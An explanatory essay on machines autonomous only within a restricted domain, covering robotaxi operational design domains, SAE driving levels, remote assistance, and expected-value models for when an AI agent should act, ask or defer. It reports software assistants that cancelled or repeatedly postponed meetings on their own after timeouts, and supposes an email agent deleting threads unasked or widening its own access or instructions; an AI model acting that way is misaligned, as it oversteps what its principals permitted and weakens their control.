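# Autonomy within a restricted domain: machines that act alone in some contexts and depend on people in others

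## What domain-restricted autonomy is

Domain-restricted autonomy means that a machine acts without human help inside a limited set of tasks and conditions, and depends on people outside it. For example, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can pick up a passenger in San Diego, drive through traffic and drop them off with nobody at the wheel. It does this only where Waymo offers the service, so a passenger going outside that area needs another way to get there. The area is growing fast. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in early September, and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described an expansion that took about a week in October.

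Even on the streets where it drives itself, the car sometimes needs help from people. When the software meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can send a question to remote staff, which Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. About 70 of these staff are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026). Remote advice is not always enough, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to climb into a Waymo, switch off the automated driving with the company's help and drive the car into a nearby garage.

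The car also depends on people for routine work. A person chooses the destination, and other people check that the car is fit for service, send it out, make sure it gets charged, repair it, and deal with the police when something happens. So "the car drives itself" is true, but driving is only one of the tasks involved in running it.

The domain is the set of tasks, conditions and permissions within which a system may act without a person approving or stepping in. For the taxi, the task is driving from pick-up to drop-off. The conditions include place, weather and time of day. The permissions are what the operator and the authorities allow. A car may be able to drive through the next town but not be permitted to, or it may be permitted to use a street but be unable to drive there safely because heavy rain has just obscured its cameras' view. The limit of the domain is its boundary, whether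 or not the system can recognise it.

### The operational design domain

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for domain-restricted autonomy. Most of it comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the car industry, publishes it. J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures how much a vehicle relies on outside help.

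SAE J3016 defines the operational design domain, or ODD, as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a fenced-off sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, along prescribed roads. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the truck is outside its ODD at midnight even if it is on a prescribed road.

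In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins gives two reasons for such limits. The system may not perceive its surroundings well enough (low, bright sun can blind a camera), or the vehicle may not act reliably enough (ice lengthens the stopping distance). Hawkins asks for evidence that the vehicle drives safely while conditions stay within the limits, detects when they no longer do, and then reaches a safe state. Detection is the difficult requirement, because the system must recognise that it has entered conditions it wasn't designed for.

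Even when a domain's boundary seems clear in writing, where it falls in practice can depend on the system's own judgement. J3016 gives the example of a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the paint is worn away for a short stretch, the feature relies on its digital map and the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. The system itself decides which gap requires a takeover.

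An ODD may also be narrower than what the technology can handle. SAE notes that a manufacturer may set its limits with revenue or risk management in mind, so a street's exclusion from the service area is weak evidence that the car could not drive there.

### Fallback, and who has to be there

J3016 separates the driving task from the fallback, which is the response when the system can no longer carry on with that task because it has reached the boundary of its domain or something has broken. The driving task covers steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing where and when to travel. In a fallback, a person may take over and keep driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. A system can drive well and still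 lack the reliable fallback that SAE's upper levels require.

There are six levels. From Level 0 to Level 2, a human does at least part of the driving and supervises whatever the system does. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A flow chart in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, which Tellis presented for a consortium of six carmakers, uses two criteria to separate the upper levels. A feature is Level 3 if it relies on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally. Otherwise, it is Level 4 if its scope of operation is limited and Level 5 if it is not.

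At Level 3, the person is the fallback. For example, when a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get around, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person in the driver's seat must take control. This handover is the weak point of the design. The person may stop watching the road but has to stay qualified, awake and able to respond. Tellis said that the interface for re-engaging such a driver still "requires invention".

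A Level 4 system provides its own fallback within its domain. Suppose a feature drives on motorways, the motorway is about to end, and the person in the driver's seat has fallen asleep. The feature may sound an alert, but it can bring the car to a safe stop even if nobody responds. The system still depends on people, but less urgently. A car parked on the shoulder stays there until somebody moves it, and J3016 describes a stranded Level 4 delivery vehicle that a remote driver takes back to its yard.

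A Level 5 system has no domain limit and can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human reasonably could. It may still have to pull over in a flood or a white-out, as a human would, and it would still need people to choose its destination and maintain it.

SAE warns against reading the levels as a ranking of sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep difficult situations away from them. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The levels also don't measure how well a feature works. The manufacturer assigns a level based on what it intends the feature to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify that level. The level identifies which person or system is supposed to catch a failure, but it takes separate evidence to show whether they do. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen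 asleep is still, by definition, the fallback.

It is also unclear whether a car that stops in a live lane of traffic has reached a minimal risk condition, because J3016 allows the condition to vary with the failure and the circumstances. According to an essay from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS), if the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, then any car that reliably stops somewhere qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 disappears.

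The essay's remedy is to separate the *attainable* condition, the best this particular system can do in its present state, from the *expected* one, which depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane may satisfy both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors the system needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, the same stop is attainable but falls short of the expected condition, and the driving system has failed. A real drawback is that someone then has to decide which parts of a car belong to the driving system (the essay gives brake actuators as an unclear case). The distinction still seems worth making, because without it a maker could meet the standard more easily by building a worse system.

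People also disagree about whether asking for remote help lowers a system's level of automation. Under J3016 it does not, because a remote assistant only gives information or advice while the system does all the driving. Waymo takes the same position. Its assistants do not steer or drive, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), although a special response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Koopman disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, where he says a case can be made that the car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, and then returns to Level 4.

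SAE's own example partly supports him. A car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Under J3016, recognising objects is part of the driving task, and here a human seems to have done it. The definitions are clearer about fallback. If the car can still reach a minimal risk condition when nobody answers its call, it meets the description of Level 4, however often it needs help to finish a trip. If it sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback, it is Level 3.

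### The same idea in a clinic and an inbox

Other fields have the same structure under different names. In medicine, for example, a device can read photographs of the retina and report whether the patient has diabetic eye disease, with no doctor interpreting the photographs first. Its domain is called its *intended use*, which covers the condition it looks for, the patients it is meant for, the camera and the setting. People still take the photographs and treat any disease the device finds. If a photograph is unreadable, the sensible fallback is to send the patient to a specialist. But if the patient is outside the intended use, say because their sight is failing from some other disease, the photograph may not show this, and the software may well return a confident answer about diabetic eye disease.

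An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or code. Its domain is its *authorization scope*, which is what its principal, the person or organisation that delegated the task, has permitted. Suppose a manager asks an agent to answer routine meeting requests from colleagues for a week. The task is clear, and so are some of the conditions (this mailbox, these senders, this week). It is less clear whether the agent may move a client meeting to make room, or delete the thread afterwards. Unlike the maker of a self-driving car, who has to think about what the car may do, the manager probably never considered these questions.

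The agent's fallback is also less straightforward than the car's. It can leave a reply in the drafts folder and ask before sending it. But if it stops after cancelling a meeting and before sending the new invitation, the rescheduling is left half done, so the agent has to plan a safe stopping point from the start.

### What keeps a system inside its domain

A thermostat stays in its domain because it can only switch the heating on and off. Someone can set it to a foolish temperature, but no malfunction will make it send an email. To extend its domain, someone would have to build a different machine.

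Other systems are able to act outside their domain, but an external block prevents them. For example, a self-driving car operator's booking service can refuse any destination beyond a geofence, which is a virtual boundary on a map, even if the car could have handled the trip. Access rights restrict software in the same way, so an agent without the password to the payroll system cannot change a salary. These blocks work regardless of the system's judgement, provided that someone has set them correctly and there is no way to get around them.

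They also need a limit that something other than the system can check. Positions and passwords are easy to check, but it is harder to check whether the lane lines are clear enough. Under J3016, Level 3 and Level 4 features are expected to monitor and enforce such limits themselves.

The remaining way to restrict a system is for the principal to tell it to stay within certain tasks. An instruction can express limits that a fence can't, such as "answer only the routine ones". But it works only if the system interprets the instruction as the principal meant it and keeps following it even when breaking it would help complete the task.

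General-purpose models depend more on blocks and instructions to keep them to a job, because lack of ability no longer does so. The retina software cannot do things like book a flight, so its maker has much less to prevent. The language model inside an email agent can also write programs, draft contracts and imitate its principal's style, and with a mail account it can do much of what a person with that account could do. Access rights help, but they are coarse, since permission to send mail covers both harmless and ruinous replies. Finer distinctions depend on the instructions or on a person who checks messages before they go out.

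Several kinds of evidence help show whether such arrangements work. Theory can show which rule for acting, asking or handing over is best if its assumptions hold. Experiments show how people and agents behave in situations set up by researchers. Outcome studies count what happened in real use, but only inside the domain that an operator chose. A case report proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often it does. Statutes and judgments settle who is legally responsible for a failure, but they don't establish whether the system was safe.

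## Rival definitions of machine autonomy

People disagree about what makes a machine autonomous, and under some definitions a system confined to a domain can't be autonomous at all. A thermostat can heat a house all winter with nobody watching it, yet most people would hesitate to call it autonomous. They hesitate less over a driverless taxi, even though it needs much more help. The differences between definitions are easiest to see with four systems: the thermostat, the taxi, the device that reads retinal photographs, and an email agent that answers a manager's routine meeting requests and asks about the rest.

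### Ability and permission

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), distinguish two properties that people conflate in everyday speech. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while it does the task. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a manager can let an email agent send messages unchecked even if it gets half the dates wrong, or check every message from an agent that never makes a mistake.

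Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when people give a machine more freedom than its ability justifies, and under-reliance when they stop it from doing what it could do well. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more on their own than NASA allowed. Because a failure would have been very expensive, a large team of engineers micromanaged them. It's not obvious that this was a mistake, because under-reliance depends on the machine's actual competence in the situation, and NASA couldn't be confident of that in advance.

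A machine with plenty of both properties, in the right balance, can still be hard to work with if people can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish.

Both properties are relative to a task. No person or machine is competent at everything, so Bradshaw and colleagues consider the term "autonomous system" strictly a misnomer. They also point out that even the simplest machine can seem autonomous if its task and surroundings are constrained enough. A thermostat works very well in a living room as long as it stays calibrated, but it would do badly as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

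Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, turn this into a ratio. A machine's *behaviour potential*, BP, is the set of all courses that events can take when it runs from any starting state, within a time limit. Its *success potential*, SP, is the subset that reaches the goal. Then

$$\text{Fulfilment} = \frac{|SP|}{|BP|}$$

where the bars stand for the size of a set. Suppose a thermostat controls an air conditioner and has 20 minutes to bring a room down to a chosen temperature. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, it succeeds from every starting temperature and its fulfilment is 1. It needs no human help, but its behaviour potential is tiny, because all it can do is switch the cooling on or off.

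An operator can remove the starting states from which a machine fails, which raises this ratio without improving the machine. If the operator takes snowstorms out of a taxi's domain, the same car succeeds in a larger share of the remaining cases. A high rate of unaided success is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the domain.

*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals under all the uncertainties without outside intervention. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" to "optimal", which means nothing until someone specifies the criterion and the constraints. Autonomy is easier to achieve for an airport train than for a car because rails and barriers remove most of the uncertainty.

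This works well for the taxi. Let U include an object in the lane that the software can't identify. The car may well be autonomous if the goal is to reach a minimal risk condition, because it can stop, but not if the goal is to finish every trip, because it sometimes has to call remote staff.

Antsaklis also proposes a level of autonomy, L, equal to the measure of G multiplied by the measure of U. For a given goal, L grows with the region in which the system can operate. Cruise control that fails on steep hills has a smaller region than a version that detects the hill ahead and changes gear. This comparison is fair because the better version handles everything the other does and more. But the goals of a taxi and an eye-screening device have no obvious common unit, so a numerical comparison between them would be mostly arbitrary.

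### One scale or several

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote vehicles, manipulators and sensors with different amounts of automation. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. In the version that later writers usually cite, they run as follows:

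- **Level 1:** the computer gives no help.
- **Levels 2 to 4:** it offers all the options, then only a few, then a single recommendation.
- **Level 5:** it carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
- **Levels 7 to 9:** it acts, then informs the person always, only on request, or only if it decides to.
- **Level 10:** it decides and acts without regard to the person.

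The size of the domain doesn't affect the level. A thermostat is near the top of the scale, although it decides almost nothing. The email agent might be at Level 7 when it answers a colleague and reports afterwards, and at Level 5 when it proposes moving a client meeting.

That makes it awkward to give the whole agent one level. Sheridan helped make the scheme more flexible in a paper with Parasuraman and Wickens. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. An average of the four levels would not describe any step in screening with the eye device: a person takes the photographs, the software analyses them, its result largely settles whether the patient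 needs a specialist, and people provide the treatment.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Any capability that people delegate to the machine counts. Under this definition, boundaries are a normal part of autonomy, and each of the four systems has at least one autonomous capability.

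The Defense Science Board had two main complaints about levels of autonomy. First, a mission consists of many functions, which change and often run at the same time. A drone may follow its route unaided while a person approves each use of a sensor, which puts it at more than one level at once. Second, development plans had treated the levels as a series of goals, although Sheridan meant them to describe who is doing what at a given moment. Developers then worked on the machine's functions and neglected how it would work with its operators, so extra staff had to fill the gaps.

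The board found systems that needed a lot of staff. Planners had expected to run 20 drone surveillance orbits, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. This is good evidence that "unmanned" can be misleading, but weaker evidence against levels of autonomy, since the growth in demand seems to explain much of the staffing. The argument about simultaneous functions is stronger because it doesn't depend on staffing numbers. SAE's driving levels partly avoid that objection because they classify one driving feature at a time.

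Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, replaces the single scale with three independent dimensions. The first is the machine's relationship with its human controller. The machine may stop and wait for a person, let a person watch and intervene, or run with nobody able to intervene. The second is the machine's complexity, and the third is the function it performs. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that act without supervision, but they perform different functions, so their mistakes have different consequences.

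In 2015 Scharre classed self-driving cars as "automated", meaning complex but rule-based, and reserved "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could directly predict from their code. Today's self-driving taxis rely heavily on trained networks, so they would probably rank higher on complexity, but that alone wouldn't mean they perform more functions or are freer from human control. Scharre considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task, and holds that no machine will reach a point of "full autonomy".

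### Autonomy as a choice by the developer

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, return to a single scale but define autonomy more narrowly, as how far an agent's developers intend it to work without its user. They distinguish this from *agency*, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on things like the agent's tools. A program that can only do sums but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse the web, write code and edit files but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

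This distinction is useful for restricted systems. Withholding the payroll password from an email agent reduces its agency but doesn't make it consult its manager more often about email.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent, its model and its tools also stay the same.

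1. **Operator:** the user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or completes code.
2. **Collaborator:** they share the plan and the work, and the user can take over any part.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks for preferences and advice, but the user can't directly take control.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
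5. **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

A manager who hears only about difficult messages is an approver. This arrangement can fail if the agent doesn't recognise which messages are difficult, or if the manager gets used to saying yes. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs one easy approval may be about as risky as one that needs none.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. After running its own tests, the body would certify a maximum level for that agent with those tools in that environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent elsewhere. This ties autonomy to a domain, although a level describes the domain only crudely.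 An agent certified for use with an approver, a person who signs off on consequential actions, could still delete an email thread without asking if nobody had thought of deletion as consequential.

A larger problem is that the proposed test measures self-sufficiency, while the definition is about what the developers intend. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach the required success rate, a user gives it more help in each round until it does, and the amount of help determines its level. An agent that never asks for help and often gets things wrong would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low autonomy level even though its developers built it to run unsupervised. A certificate would be most useful in this case of over-trust, so the examiners would also have to record how often the agent acts without asking.

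The scheme defines the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which works poorly outside the software for which the scheme was written. In a taxi, the user is the passenger. A taxi that phoned remote staff at every junction would look highly autonomous under the scheme because its passenger would still have nothing to do.

### Stricter definitions

Some researchers think that a system isn't autonomous if somebody else decides what it is for. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, Michael Luck and his co-authors define autonomy by whether a system generates its own goals. None of the four systems meets this condition. The email agent sets itself small goals, such as finding a free hour on Thursday, but they all serve a goal the manager gave it.

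The roboticist Tim Smithers came to define autonomy more strictly. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, quote his 1992 description of autonomous systems as ones that perform specific tasks in particular environments "reliably and robustly". A good driverless taxi would meet that description. Smithers later argued that autonomy should keep its literal Greek meaning of making one's own laws, and that regulating oneself by laws from elsewhere is not enough. By that definition, neither the taxi nor the other three would be autonomous.

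Froese and colleagues also describe a tradition from theoretical biology in which an autonomous system has to produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does. In their view, definitions based on behaviour are so easy to satisfy that the word "autonomy" may become meaningless, while the biological ones exclude almost everything engineers build.

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. For her, a system has more autonomy if its own history shapes its responses, if it generated its controlling mechanisms itself, and if it can reflect on them and change them. By these criteria, a thermostat has almost no autonomy. Trained software is harder to place because its mechanisms are only partly imposed. Developers choose its data and training objective, but they don't write the rules it ends up with.

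The strictest definition in official use is in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology. The standard, as quoted in *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, defines an autonomous system as one capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. By this definition, a system that can change neither its domain nor its goal is not autonomous, even if it works well alone.

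bidt objects that this contradicts several other definitions, which assume that people set the goal. The German engineering academy acatech, for example, calls a system autonomous if it reaches a predetermined goal by adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. There is also a stranger consequence. The ISO wording concerns what a system is *capable* of, whether or not anyone permits it. Suppose an email agent can rewrite its own instructions or give itself access to another mailbox. It might then be autonomous because its authorization scope has failed to contain it.

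The EU Machinery Regulation takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all essential safety functions work within its area of travel and operation "without permanent interaction of an operator". The definition includes a restricted area, and the word "permanent" allows occasional help. bidt also sensibly objects that if an essential safety function stops working, the machine ceases to be autonomous under this definition, though one would expect it only to become unsafe.

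### Fitted to a place

On an ecological view, a machine is autonomous relative to a particular environment, not in general. David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, called a robot or an animal self-sufficient if it can keep itself supplied, above all with energy, while it does what it has to do in its environment. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer, whom Froese and colleagues quote, wanted autonomous agents to function without human "intervention, supervision, or instruction". How hard this standard is to meet depends on the environment, and in some environments it is trivial.

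Boden describes simulated insect-like robots that show how closely a machine can fit its environment. Researchers let the robots' control networks evolve for a particular task. If a robot could manage without its whiskers, the network sometimes lost its connections to them and used the freed units for vision. If the task was very simple, the robot might also lose the use of one eye. These losses do no harm in the environment where the robot evolved, though losing its whiskers would presumably be a serious handicap in the dark.

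On this view, the taxi is self-sufficient at driving on the streets it was built for, but not as a whole, because people have to charge and repair it. Needing a particular environment doesn't make it less self-sufficient, since a fish needs one too.

The table gives the results for the four systems. Each result follows from the wording of the definition, and some also require a judgement about how the system is set up.

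| Definition | Can a confined system count? | Thermostat | Driverless taxi | Eye-screening device | Email agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Yes, for its task | Yes | For driving, except when it needs remote advice | For reading photographs, not taking them | Depends on its accuracy |
| Self-directedness | Yes | High | High during a trip | High for the reading | High for routine replies only |
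| Share of starts that succeed unaided | Yes | Can reach 1 | Rises as the domain narrows | Rises as the domain narrows | Rises as the domain narrows |
| Stated goals and uncertainties | Yes, once stated | Yes, in an ordinary house | For stopping, not for finishing every trip | For readable photographs of suitable patients | For requests it can settle alone |
| Ten levels | Yes, at any level | Near 10 | 7 or higher for most driving decisions | 4 if staff decide on referral, higher if not | 7 for routine replies, 5 for others |
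| Four functions | Yes | All automatic | Mostly automatic | Analysis automatic, photography manual | Varies with the message |
| Delegated capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control, complexity and function | Yes, for a named function | Unsupervised but simple | Complex, with help available | Complex, unsupervised reading | Complex, partly supervised |
| Design without user involvement | Yes | High | High, if the passenger is the user | High once staff have taken the photographs | Approver level |
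| Adapting without detailed programming | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if its software is trained | Yes |
| Own goals or laws | Only if it sets them itself | No | No | No | No, only smaller goals |
| Self-production | Only if it maintains itself | No | No | No | No |
| Self-generated control, by degree | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Only if it can change its domain or goal | No | No | No | Only if it can widen its own task or access |
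| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Not mobile | Fits the wording | Not mobile | Not mobile |
| Fit to an environment | Yes, always | A heated house | Suitable streets and a staffed depot | A clinic with trained staff | A mailbox and an available manager |

### Whether restricted autonomy is only automation

Whether a machine with a fixed job in a fixed area is merely automated depends on what "automated" means. Goodrich and colleagues describe a common usage in which automation carries out a fixed pattern of actions, while autonomy involves responding to changes in the environment. A toaster on a timer burns thin bread, but one that senses how brown the bread is can stop in time. Both are confined to toasting, so the restriction can't be what separates them. By this test, the driverless taxi and the email agent are clearly more than automation.

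The objection conflates having one's own goals with having a large domain. If "automated" means that somebody else chose the goal, the objection applies to the four systems, but it would also apply to a car that could drive anywhere on Earth and whose passenger chose the destination. An animal in a zoo, by contrast, is confined by a fence but decides for itself when to eat and sleep.

If autonomy requires only working unaided within limits, thermostats have it, and the word no longer identifies anything new about taxis or AI agents. According to bidt, the difference is complexity, in that developers can't specify in advance what the system should do in every situation and so can't always predict what it will do. This seems the best reason to keep a separate word for such systems. It is also a reason to test them differently from thermostats, because reading the program won't reveal everything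 they may do.

For most practical purposes, the label "autonomous" matters less than the details of when a machine can work alone and when it needs people. A hospital choosing an eye-screening device needs to know which patients it suits and who deals with an unreadable photograph. The label matters more when a rule or contract depends on it. A farm machine that runs alone in one field can meet the EU's definition of autonomous mobile machinery but not the ISO definition, which requires a machine to be able to change its own job. A contract for an "autonomous" tractor that cited the ISO standard would, on paper, require that ability.

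The word "autonomy" also affects how much people trust a machine. The Defense Science Board found that it made some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, which held back the use of functions that already worked, such as automatic landing. A car owner may make the opposite mistake and take "autonomous" to mean that nobody needs to watch the road.

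## Formal models of when to act, ask or hand over

A system that can either act or ask a person should act alone only if acting has the higher expected value. That depends on how likely the system is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, how good the person's help is, and how much time and effort it takes. Most formal models build on this comparison. They differ mainly in what they assume about the person, who may be wrong, slow to answer or busy with something else.

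### The basic rule

Suppose an email agent is about to move a meeting. Let a right action be worth 1 and a wrong one cost *L*, and let *p* be the chance that the agent is right. The expected value of acting is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

If the agent asks instead, the interruption costs *c*, and its manager makes the right choice with probability *h*. The expected value of asking is

$$h - (1-h)L - c$$

Acting is better when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

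$$p > h - \frac{c}{1+L}$$

Suppose an agent loses 20 points for a wrong action and 0.5 points for asking its manager a question. If the manager is always right, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right exceeds 97.6%. If a mistake loses 200 points, the threshold is 99.75%. So an agent that is right 99 times out of 100 should move a routine meeting by itself, but ask about a meeting where a mistake would be ten times as bad.

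If a mistake has a value of −20 but the manager is right only 90% of the time, the threshold for acting falls to 87.6%, because asking no longer guarantees a good decision. At that threshold, asking and acting both have an expected value of −1.6. If leaving the meeting alone has a value of 0, the agent should leave it alone unless its chance of being right is above 95.2%. The 87.6% threshold therefore applies only where somebody has to decide, as when a patient either will or won't see a specialist.

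The threshold can also be much lower. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has failed at a task and can either make the repair that fits its diagnosis or first ask a person one question. Its expected loss is 11 − 10*p* if it acts and 6 − 1.5*p* if it asks, where *p* is the chance that its diagnosis is right, so it should ask only when *p* is below 59%. This assumes that asking adds 3 to the loss. If asking adds 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask. Because *p* depends on the robot's own accuracy, a robot that is bad at diagnosis should ask even about faults that a better program could identify.

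This kind of rule goes back to early work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to correct readings, errors and rejections (declining to classify a character). In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), he derived the best rule for rejecting and the relation between errors and rejections. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise the approach in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a constant *c* for a rejection, the machine should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. The meeting example with an infallible manager has the same form. The gap between a right and a wrong action is 21, and the penalty for asking is 2.4% of that gap, so the threshold is 100% minus 2.4%, or 97.6%.

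A higher threshold means fewer errors and more rejections. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine rejects at each threshold, in principle without checking any of its answers. This works only if the machine's probabilities are correct.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected value to a wider choice than Chow's, which was only between answering and rejecting. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to create appointments. A classifier, which Horvitz trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value.

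This produces two thresholds. Using the earlier numbers, suppose a wanted action is worth 1, an unwanted one is worth −20, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.5 whether the user says yes or no. The system should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the action is below 50%, ask if it is between 50% and 97.5%, and act if it is higher.

The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting should rise. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, so the threshold should fall. LookOut let users set either the thresholds or how bad each outcome would be. Setting a threshold directly is easier, but it still implies a judgment about how bad those outcomes are. In the example above, a user who lets the program act at 90% is treating a mistake as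 only ten times as bad as a question.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the user's wishes are uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user finish the job, so a wrong guess was easy to correct. An email agent does much the same when it saves a reply as a draft.

### People who may not answer

All of this assumes that the person answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe what happened when people did not. Their research group at the University of Southern California had started using software assistants called Fridays, each of which worked for one person, rescheduling meetings, finding presenters and ordering lunch.

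In an early version, a Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to leave a decision to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

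Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between acting and asking with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. For a strategy without such a step, the expected value is

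$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[Q(t) - W(t)]\,dt$$

where *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until then. The agent should take control back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own.

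No single time limit suits every decision. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether they wanted to give a presentation. A five-minute limit works well if the agent's decision would be about as good as the user's, but badly if the user's would be ten times better.

In some cases the agent should never take control back. If each minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same, the agent faces the same choice after an hour as it did at the start, so if asking was right then, waiting is still right. Taking control back makes more sense when each further minute does more harm than the last, as when people waiting in a meeting room grow more and more annoyed. Postponing gives the user more time to answer, which is most useful when the chance of an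 answer is moderate. The extra time makes little difference if the user is about to reply anyway or will never reply.

The value of asking depends on what the agent does if no answer comes. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the agent has a 90% chance of being right, and its manager is always right but answers in time only half the time. Acting immediately has an expected value of −1.1. Asking first raises that to −0.55 if the agent acts when no answer comes, and to 0 if it leaves the meeting alone instead. A car in moving traffic has no such harmless option, because stopping is also risky and a handover gives the person only seconds to respond.

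The new version ran around the clock for months and made thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible. Some users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions, whatever expected value the agent calculated.

### Several agents and one person

Asking a person is less worthwhile when other questions are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. In one of its examples, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent can ask the person, search old records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it.

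Repeated searching becomes less worthwhile because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. If the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two failures, 14%.

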